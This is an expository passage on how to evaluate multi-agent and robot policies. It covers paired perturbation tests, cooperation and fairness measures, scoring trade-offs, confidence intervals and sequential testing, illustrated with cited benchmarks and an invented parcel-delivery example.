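One way to test a team under changed conditions is to keep the partners the same and search for situations the team handles badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan et al., 2023) did this for TiZero, a leading policy for simulated 11-a-side football that had trained for 45 days, and found situations in which it made clear tactical mistakes. Such a search shows that weaknesses exist, but it does not measure how often they would matter in ordinary matches.

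A paired test measures the average effect of a specified change. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 policies this way, each controlling a single robot that handles objects in simulation. Each of the 8,000 cases has two versions with the same task, starting state and random seed. In the first version, nothing unexpected happens. In the second, the simulator replays the robot's actions from the first version exactly until the robot approaches an object, then makes one change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle, and the robot continues from there. Because the two versions are identical up to the change, a difference in outcome can't come from a worse start.

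Every policy did worse with the changes, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows the outcomes for MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate in both versions.

| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the change | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Fails without the change | 264 | 1,309 |

The policy's success rate fell 13.4 points, from 80.3% to 66.9%. It lost 1,336 successes, or 20.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and gained 264.

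The SmolVLA policy had the smallest net loss, 11.0 points, but it initially succeeded in only 26.1% of cases and lost 56.1% of those successes. When a policy rarely succeeds, its success rate can't fall far, so a small drop doesn't show that it is robust.

Pairing also improves precision. With MolmoAct2's results, the standard error of the difference is about 0.48 percentage points. Two unpaired sets of 8,000 episodes with the same success rates would give a standard error of 0.69, and would need roughly twice as many episodes to match the paired test's precision.

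The timing of a change can matter as much as what changes. Zhang and colleagues compared moving the camera before the robot's first action with moving it partway through, using 1,000 cases per policy.

| Policy | Camera stays in place | Camera moves before the start | Camera moves during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

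All three did better when the camera moved later, probably because they had already made progress from the familiar view. A test that changes the conditions only at the start would overstate the effect of a mid-task change in these cases. HiMem-WAM's rates in the first and last columns are nearly identical, but between them it lost 66 successes and gained 67.

These percentages describe single robots, but the design would work for teams. In the parcel task, an evaluator could run the same first five minutes twice, disable one of the four robots in the second version, and see whether the other three take over its parcels. Replacing that robot with one from another training run would test how the team copes with a new partner. Exact replay is practical in a simulator but not in a warehouse, where the two versions would differ even before the robot was disabled or replaced.

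### Which claims need which test

No evaluator needs to run all these tests for every system. The intended claim determines which of them are relevant.

| Claim | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| These particular agents can do the task together | Self-play in new episodes |
| Separate training runs produce compatible agents | Cross-play between runs |
| The agent can work with people | Games with people, or a weaker test with models of people |
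| The agent can work with many kinds of partner | A varied pool of partners, checked for sabotage |
| The policy can withstand an opponent that targets it | New opponents trained against the fixed policy |
| One policy is stronger than another | Direct matches, plus results against each type of opponent |
| The team can cope with a particular disruption | Paired episodes with and without it |

A fixed team may never have to work with unfamiliar partners. If a company sells four parcel robots as a set and always updates them together, a low cross-play score is irrelevant to whether they can clear the shelf. A private convention may even help, as it does for the pair that earns 1 point instead of 0.9 in the lever game.

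Selecting a team by cross-play, which tests agents from separate training runs together, could lead to a worse choice if the team's members will always play together. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. The first level of Off-Belief Learning, which discourages private conventions, scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play. Selecting by cross-play would favor Off-Belief Learning, which is better for three agents from separate training runs, even if the agents will always play together and Other-Play is the better choice.

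The relevant test can change while a robot is in use. If one of the four parcel robots breaks and the company replaces it with a newer model, the original self-play score no longer measures the current team's performance. The company needs to test the new robot with the three old ones, including in the aisle where they must pass each other.

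## Choosing a set of measures and reporting them

Watching episodes and changing partners can reveal a fault in a team, such as robots blocking each other in an aisle. To report how often the fault occurs, or to compare two policies, the evaluator needs a measure that applies the same rule to every episode.

### From an observed fault to a measure

In the invented parcel task, policy A shares the work among four robots. Suppose reviewers notice that two robots sometimes meet in an aisle and stop. The evaluator can turn this observation into a measure in four steps.

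1. Name the behavior narrowly enough that two people would look for the same thing. "Aisle blockage" works better than "poor coordination."
2. Define it from logged states. For example, a blockage occurs when two robots in an aisle are within a meter of each other and neither moves more than 10 cm for ten seconds.
3. Run the rule on episodes that reviewers have already labeled, and watch the ones where the rule and the reviewers disagree.
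4. Settle on a final rule and apply it to fresh episodes.

Suppose the reviewers marked a blockage in 20 of 100 episodes, and the rule flags 26, including 18 of those 20. The evaluator watches the eight false alarms and finds that in six, the robots were queuing to unload. Changing the rule to exclude queuing leaves 20 flags, 18 of them correct. This result probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because the evaluator adjusted the rule to fit these episodes. A second labeled batch gives a fairer estimate, and the reported frequency of blockages should come from episodes that the evaluator didn't use to write the rule.

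### How evenly agents share the work

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECoBench*, a benchmark for teams of AI agents in a simulated home, measure division of labor by counting the sub-goals each agent completes. If *sᵢ* is agent *i*'s share of all completed sub-goals and *n* is the number of agents,

division of labor = (1 − Σ*sᵢ*²) / (1 − 1/*n*).

The value is 0 if one agent completes everything and 1 if all agents complete the same number. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs in the opposite direction. If *xᵢ* is the amount agent *i* completes or earns, and *x̄* is the average over agents,

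Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

The table applies both to invented parcel teams.

| Share of parcels carried by each robot | Division of labor | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 28%, 24%, 24%, 24% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 34%, 33%, 33%, 0% | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.00 | 0.75 |

In the second row, one robot does nothing and division of labor is still 0.89, so the evaluator should also report the smallest share. The highest possible Gini coefficient for *n* robots is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.75 for four robots and 0.5 for two. Raw values therefore can't be compared across teams of different sizes.

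Small counts can also keep division of labor below 1 even when the work is split as evenly as possible. If two agents complete three sub-goals, the most even split is two to one, which gives a value of 0.89. The value also depends on whether the evaluator calculates it for each episode or for all episodes together. If two robots alternate, each doing all the work in every other episode, the value is 0 in each episode and 1 overall.

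The Gini coefficient is undefined when nobody has anything, because the mean is then zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to the mean. A group with nothing then gets a Gini coefficient of 0, the value for perfect equality.

### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Equality therefore has to be reported alongside a measure of output. Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argue that no single number can adequately describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. They proposed four measures for a game in which agents harvest a shared resource that they can deplete. Agents can also tag one another, which temporarily removes the tagged agent from play.

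| Measure | Calculation | How a high value can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Sum of all agents' returns, divided by the length of the episode | One agent may collect everything |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the returns | All agents may collect equally little |
| Sustainability | Average time step at which agents collect rewards | The agents may just start late |
| Peace | Average number of agent steps not spent tagged out | The agents may never meet |

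In a hypothetical episode of 1,000 steps, agents that harvest steadily have a sustainability of about 500. If they exhaust the resource by step 200, their sustainability is about 100. The same formula would be a poor measure for the parcel task because it would give late deliveries a higher score even though a truck is waiting.

The measures can also conflict. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, report that tagging in the 2017 study raised rewards over time because fewer agents harvested at once, which put less pressure on the resource. They also report that keeping others away from the resource made harvesting more sustainable but less equal. A designer who wanted to combine the measures into one score would have to decide how much equality to give up for sustainability.

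*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) follows the same approach for language-model agents that share a resource. It adds measures of how long the resource survives and what percentage of actions exceed the sustainable limit.

### Conflicting actions and failed handovers

Liu and colleagues also measure how agents interfere with or help one another. The conflicting-action rate is the average fraction of actions that conflict, such as two agents grabbing the same object. The handover failure rate is the average fraction of attempted handovers that fail.

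The agents are language models that can process images, and they control simulated people in a home. Each of the 96 tasks has one version in which every agent can enter all the rooms and another in which each agent can enter only its own rooms, so the agents have to hand objects to each other. The table shows results for teams of two, with and without messages.

| Model | Messages | Success in shared rooms | Conflicting actions | Success in separate rooms | Failed handovers |
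|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | Yes | 83.3% | 1.9% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | No | 71.9% | 2.3% | 17.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | Yes | 80.2% | 2.0% | 36.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | No | 58.3% | 2.8% | 7.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-VL | Yes | 45.8% | 1.0% | 7.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-VL | No | 27.4% | 1.7% | 4.2% | None attempted |

Messages raised the success rate for all three models, most for Gemma4-31B in separate rooms. But the handover failure rate is a poor guide to which team is better. With messages, Qwen3-32B-VL failed slightly fewer of its handovers than Gemma4-31B but had less than half its success rate. The failure rate covers only attempted handovers, so it leaves out necessary ones that were never tried. Liu and colleagues rightly give no failure rate in the last row, since a zero would have been the best result in the column. Evaluators should report the number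 of attempts with any failure rate.

Conflicts made up only 1% to 3% of actions, but grab conflicts occurred in 22.9% of shared-room episodes across all models and team sizes. Those episodes had a success rate of 71.4%, 9 percentage points lower than the other shared-room episodes. This doesn't prove that the conflicts caused the failures, because larger teams and longer tasks offer more opportunities for both.

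Comparisons across team sizes have the same problem. Qwen3-32B-VL succeeded in 84.4% of shared-room tasks with four agents and 74.0% with five, and duplicate grabs rose to 57.4% with five. But the team had a fixed budget of 60 steps, so each agent had 15 steps in a team of four and only 12 in a team of five, which may explain some of the decline in success.

### The share of actions that contributed

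*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a team's activity helped it succeed. The benchmark has 100 main tasks in an online role-playing game, each for three to 20 language-model agents with different skills and equipment. It does not include physical robots.

The calculation starts with the actions that directly completed the task, such as crafting the required item. A language model then works backward through the rounds. For each earlier action, it decides whether that action enabled one already on the list, and if so adds it. The result, which Shu and colleagues call causal collaboration effectiveness, is

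contributing actions / all actions.

In one task, three agents make a magic staff. The lumberjack gives logs to the woodworker and the wizard, who need them for later steps. In the example, 12 of the 27 actions (44%) contributed.

A failed task scores 0 by definition, which strongly affects the averages. The last column of the table excludes failed tasks. Its value for DeepSeek R1-70B is calculated from the two columns before it.

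| Model | Tasks completed | Contributing share, all tasks | Contributing share, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that even for the best model, fewer than a third of actions contribute. That is true only if every action in a failed task counts as wasted. In completed tasks, more than half of the actions contributed for all four models, and the ranking changes. The average over all tasks is roughly the success rate multiplied by the last column, so it mostly repeats the success rate. The last column isn't a fair ranking either, because each model completed a different set of tasks. Comparing two models on the tasks both completed would be fairer. None of the four was among the strongest models by late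 2026, so the success rates are out of date.

To check the language model's judgments, a person independently labeled 84 actions and agreed with the model on 69 of them, with a kappa of 0.64. Replacing the model with either of two others didn't change the ranking of the agents. The model was instructed to include any action that was even somewhat helpful, so Shu and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit.

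The share of actions that contribute also depends on what counts as an action. In the game, every agent has to act in every round, and sleeping is an action. If the log for policy B in the parcel task records a "wait" for each parked robot at every step, at most a quarter of the actions can contribute, whereas all of them could if it records only movements. The share can also be calculated for each agent by dividing its contributing actions by all its actions. With waits included, it would be high for B's working robot and zero for the other three.

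### Why a measure may point to the wrong cause

An accurate measure of a fault can still suggest the wrong explanation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a language model in a simulation where each holds information that others need. Agents lose nothing by sharing it, and all have instructions to maximize the group's total revenue. The researchers measured the Gini coefficient of completed tasks, the response rate (truthful replies as a percentage of requests) and pipeline efficiency (the share of ready tasks that agents submit).

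Teams of OpenAI's o3-mini and teams of Claude Sonnet 4 divided the completed tasks with nearly the same evenness, with Gini coefficients of 0.075 and 0.078. But the o3-mini teams completed 50% of what perfect play would achieve, while the Claude teams completed 65%.

The more capable model o3 reached only 17% of perfect play. Its response rate was 60% and its pipeline efficiency 45%, which suggests that its agents had trouble finishing their own work. To test this, the researchers used a program to automate one side of the exchange at a time. When the program answered every request, o3 reached 95%. When the program made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks, o3 reached 15%. Its main weakness was therefore sharing information.

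The response rate was no better as a diagnosis for o3-mini, which had a rate of 95% but reached only 17% when the program made the requests, possibly because the rate also counts information nobody asked for, which can offset ignored requests. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a rate of 108% for this reason. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily. An evaluator still has to change one part of the process to find out which part is failing.

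### Measuring the quality of movement

Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, tested robot policies on eight simulated tasks that use two arms. Besides success and partial progress, they recorded time, path length, collisions, slips, differences between the arms' heights and speeds, and jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a low value means smooth motion. For gripper positions *x* recorded every Δ*t* seconds, they average the size of

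(*x*ₜ₊₃ − 3*x*ₜ₊₂ + 3*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ) / (Δ*t*)³.

In a box-packing task, the policies π0.5 and ACT had similar success rates, each with a 95% interval of about 14 percentage points in either direction, but they moved very differently. The figures for humans come only from successful demonstrations.

| Packing a box | π0.5 | ACT | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 54% | 48% | 100% |
| Jerk of the grippers | 27.6 m/s³ | 6.8 m/s³ | 28.2 m/s³ |
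| Path length of the grippers | 4.6 m | 1.7 m | 1.3 m |

Choosing between the two policies on success alone would miss a fourfold difference in jerk. Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate led in only 34 of the 104 comparisons (33%) on other measures.

A policy chosen at random from the six would lead about 17% of the time, so the most successful policy's percentage is better than chance. The 104 comparisons also overlap, since three of the measures are versions of path length and rise and fall almost together. Some of the other policies' wins mean little. When passing a cube between the arms, the policy GR00T had the fewest slips, none, but it also had no successes and made 1% progress. A robot that hardly ever holds an object has few chances to drop it, and agents that attempt no handovers likewise have no failed ones.

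Success rate also separated the policies better than any other measure. Wang and colleagues calculated each measure's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across policies divided by their mean. For success rate, it was at least 1 in every task and condition, partly because the mean success rate was small. In the box task, the coefficient was about 1.1 for the success rate and 0.3 for the failure rate, although the two rates contain the same information. It was 0.4 for jerk. Still, success rates on that task ranged from 0% to 54%, and a reader could not tell from jerk which robots can pack a box. The additional measures are most useful for comparing policies whose success rates are close.

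### When equality or smoothness is the wrong target

ACT moved more smoothly than the human operators in all eight tasks, but its best success rate was 48%. Wang and colleagues explain that people steering a robot make small corrections, which increase jerk. The task may need those corrections. A motionless robot has a jerk of zero, so a developer who optimizes for smoothness could end up with a robot that barely moves. A limit on jerk makes sense if rough motion damages the goods or the robot, and the evaluator can set the limit at the level where damage begins.

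Equal work is a poor target when agents differ in ability. Suppose one parcel robot can deliver 12 parcels in ten minutes and the other three can deliver four each. At full capacity they deliver 24, with a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If all four have to deliver the same number, the total drops to 16 and the coefficient is 0. It is more sensible to divide each robot's parcels by its capacity before calculating the coefficient, which gives 0 when all four work at full capacity. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Fairness over Equality* for games in which the players are in unequal positions. In Checkers, the game with apples and lemons, the best team strategy can leave one player with a negative score.

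Idle time can mislead in the same way. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, counted how often agents chose each action in a simulated warehouse. The more successful algorithms relied heavily on the action for doing nothing, which the team's return didn't show. Penalizing idle time would therefore have counted against the better teams. However, their formula exaggerates differences because it applies an exponential function to the counts. An action used 60 times would appear to have a share of almost 100% against one used 50 times, so the results show which action was most common but not by how much.

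### Weighted sums, minimum requirements and separate columns

An evaluator with several measures has to decide whether to combine them. For example, a hypothetical scoring system starts a parcel team with 100 points, then subtracts one point for every ten seconds the team takes to clear the shelf and a fixed number for every collision.

| Team | Time | Collisions | Score at 5 points per collision | Score at 10 points per collision |
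|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 540 seconds | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| Fast | 400 seconds | 2 | 50 | 40 |
| Very fast | 300 seconds | 2 | 60 | 50 |

With a penalty of 5, each collision lowers the score as much as 50 extra seconds would, so the fast team beats the careful one despite colliding twice. Doubling the penalty puts the careful team ahead of the fast team but not ahead of the very fast one. Four robots need at least 150 seconds to deliver 20 parcels, and the limit is 600 seconds, so speed can add at most 45 points. Only a penalty above 45 would ensure that speed can't make up for a collision. A penalty that large is effectively a ban, and it is clearer to say that any collision fails the episode.

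A weighted sum of measures is reasonable when there is a real exchange rate between them. If a late truck costs the company $200 and a damaged parcel costs $50, the total cost is a meaningful number. There is usually no such rate for injuries or for a claim about cooperation.

A minimum requirement prevents trade-offs, but it ignores differences between policies on the same side of the threshold. Checking it also requires enough episodes, since a few without a collision don't show that collisions are rare. Separate columns keep differences visible and let readers apply their own priorities. But they may not produce a ranking, and a developer can advertise whichever column looks best. Comparing two equally good policies on 13 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false difference, gives a 49% chance of at least one.

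For most multi-robot tasks, it is best to set limits on serious harms, choose one main measure before the test, and report the other measures in separate columns.

### Intervals for a success rate

If a team succeeds in 18 of 20 episodes, its measured success rate is 90%, but a team with a somewhat lower or higher true rate could easily get the same result. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. The familiar formula, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 77% to 103% here, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. For a measured rate *p* from *n* episodes, its limits are

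(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, this gives about 70% to 97%.

If one team succeeds in 18 of 20 episodes and another in 16 of 20, the second team's success rate has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%, so 20 episodes each are far too few to establish that the first team is better. With 200 episodes each and the same success rates, the 10-point difference has an interval of about 3 to 17 points, and the evaluator can be fairly confident that the first team is better.

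### Training seeds and episodes

These intervals describe one finished policy. A claim about a training method also has to account for differences between training runs, each of which starts from its own random seed. If the true success rate varies between runs with standard deviation *σ*ᵣ, and individual episodes vary with standard deviation *σ*ₑ, the standard error of the mean over *S* runs with *n* episodes each is

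√(*σ*ᵣ²/*S* + *σ*ₑ²/(*Sn*)).

More episodes per run reduce only the second term. In an invented case, *σ*ᵣ is 10 percentage points and *σ*ₑ is 40.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3.6 points |

Using ten times as many episodes barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 500 over twice as many training runs reduces it by a quarter. Training usually takes most of the compute, so researchers often have few runs.

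Treating all episodes as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is. In the earlier case of five training runs, four teams always win and the fifth never does. If each team is tested 100 times, a Wilson interval for 400 successes in 500 episodes is 76% to 83%, while an interval based on the five runs is about 24% to 100%. The narrower interval is right for those five teams, but the wider one is closer to what someone training a sixth should expect.

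Researchers often summarize runs with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90 and 100, the interquartile mean is the average of 75, 80, 80 and 85, which is 80. The ordinary mean is 72.5, because the run that scored 0 lowers it. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a single extreme run than the mean, and it uses more of the data than the median.

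The interquartile mean can hide important failures because it drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks with ten runs each, and an algorithm scores zero in every run of one task. If the evaluator pools all 40 scores, those ten zeros are the lowest quarter and are left out of the mean. Evaluators should therefore report the individual scores next to the summary, at least in a plot.

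### Stopping a comparison early

Trials on physical robots are slow, so an evaluator may want to stop as soon as one policy is clearly better. Repeatedly checking an ordinary statistical test and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives, because each check is another chance for a random difference to appear significant. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a method that allows a check after every trial and accepts partial credit, such as the share of a rubric's sub-goals that the robot reached.

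The evaluator tests the old and new policies in pairs and gives each trial a score from 0 to 1. The evidence that the new policy is better, *X*, starts at 1. After each pair, the evaluator multiplies it by

1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀),

where *r*₁ is the new policy's score and *r*₀ the old one's. The number *ξ*, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the pair counts, and the method sets it using only earlier trials. For a 5% error rate, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better when *X* reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

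If the new policy is no better on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, *X* then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the new policy scores 0.4 higher in every pair and *ξ* stays at 0.5. Each pair then multiplies *X* by 1.2, so *X* passes 20 after 17 pairs and the evaluator can stop.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing data on robots that handle objects. The table shows the total number of trials. STEP is an earlier sequential method that uses only pass-or-fail results.

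| Data | Fixed number of trials | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five tasks on physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE needed 70% fewer trials than the fixed plan in simulation and 43% fewer on physical robots. These savings depend on how many trials the original researchers planned. Much of the improvement over STEP comes from using partial credit. WSR, an older method, needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on physical robots when given the same partial-credit scores. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage in other comparisons, including some with continuous scores.

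Partial credit also changes what a comparison tests. In the apple-cutting task, N-SCORE reached a decision after 29 trials per policy, while none of the pass-or-fail methods had reached one after 50. That decision shows that the new policy makes more progress on average, but it doesn't show that the policy finishes the task more often. One of the pancake policies reached 80% of its sub-goals but succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

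The method requires independent trials and scores with a known minimum and maximum. It compares two trained policies, so a claim about training methods still needs several training runs of each method. When testing stops early, the observed difference tends to be too large, because a lucky streak makes stopping more likely. An evaluator who needs to know the size of the improvement as well as its direction should continue testing.

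### Results for the parcel example

In the invented parcel task, one training run produced policy A and another produced policy B. The evaluator tested each policy on 200 new episodes with 20 parcels and another 200 with 40. An episode succeeds if the team delivers at least 90% of the parcels in ten minutes and breaks no safety rule. Parentheses show 95% Wilson intervals.

| Measure (all values invented) | Policy A | Policy B |
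|---|---|---|
| Success with 20 parcels | 80% (74% to 85%) | 90% (85% to 93%) |
| Average share carried by the busiest robot | 28% | 100% |
| Episodes with an aisle blockage | 15% (11% to 21%) | Not applicable, as only one robot moves |
| Success with 40 parcels | 75% (69% to 80%) | 0% (0% to 2%) |

Which policy is better depends on the claim being made. With 20 parcels, policy B is better by 10 percentage points, but with 40 it can't succeed, because its one working robot can make only 20 trips in ten minutes.

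| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The team can usually clear the normal load in time | Supported for both, and B is more reliable |
| The robots share the work | Supported for A, false for B |
| The robots coordinate their movements | Not established for A, false for B |
| The normal load requires four robots | False, because one robot can deliver it |
| The team can usually handle twice the load | Supported for A, false for B |
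| B's training method is better than A's | Not established, because there is only one run of each |
| The team can work with a replacement robot | Not tested |

The evaluator can't yet say whether A's robots coordinate, because each may be clearing only its own section of the shelf. The evaluator could test this by closing one of the two aisles halfway through an episode, so that all four robots have to use the other. If they take turns, blockages should stay rare. The evaluator should also run the same episodes with robots that ignore one another's positions. If those robots do just as well, this test doesn't require coordination either.
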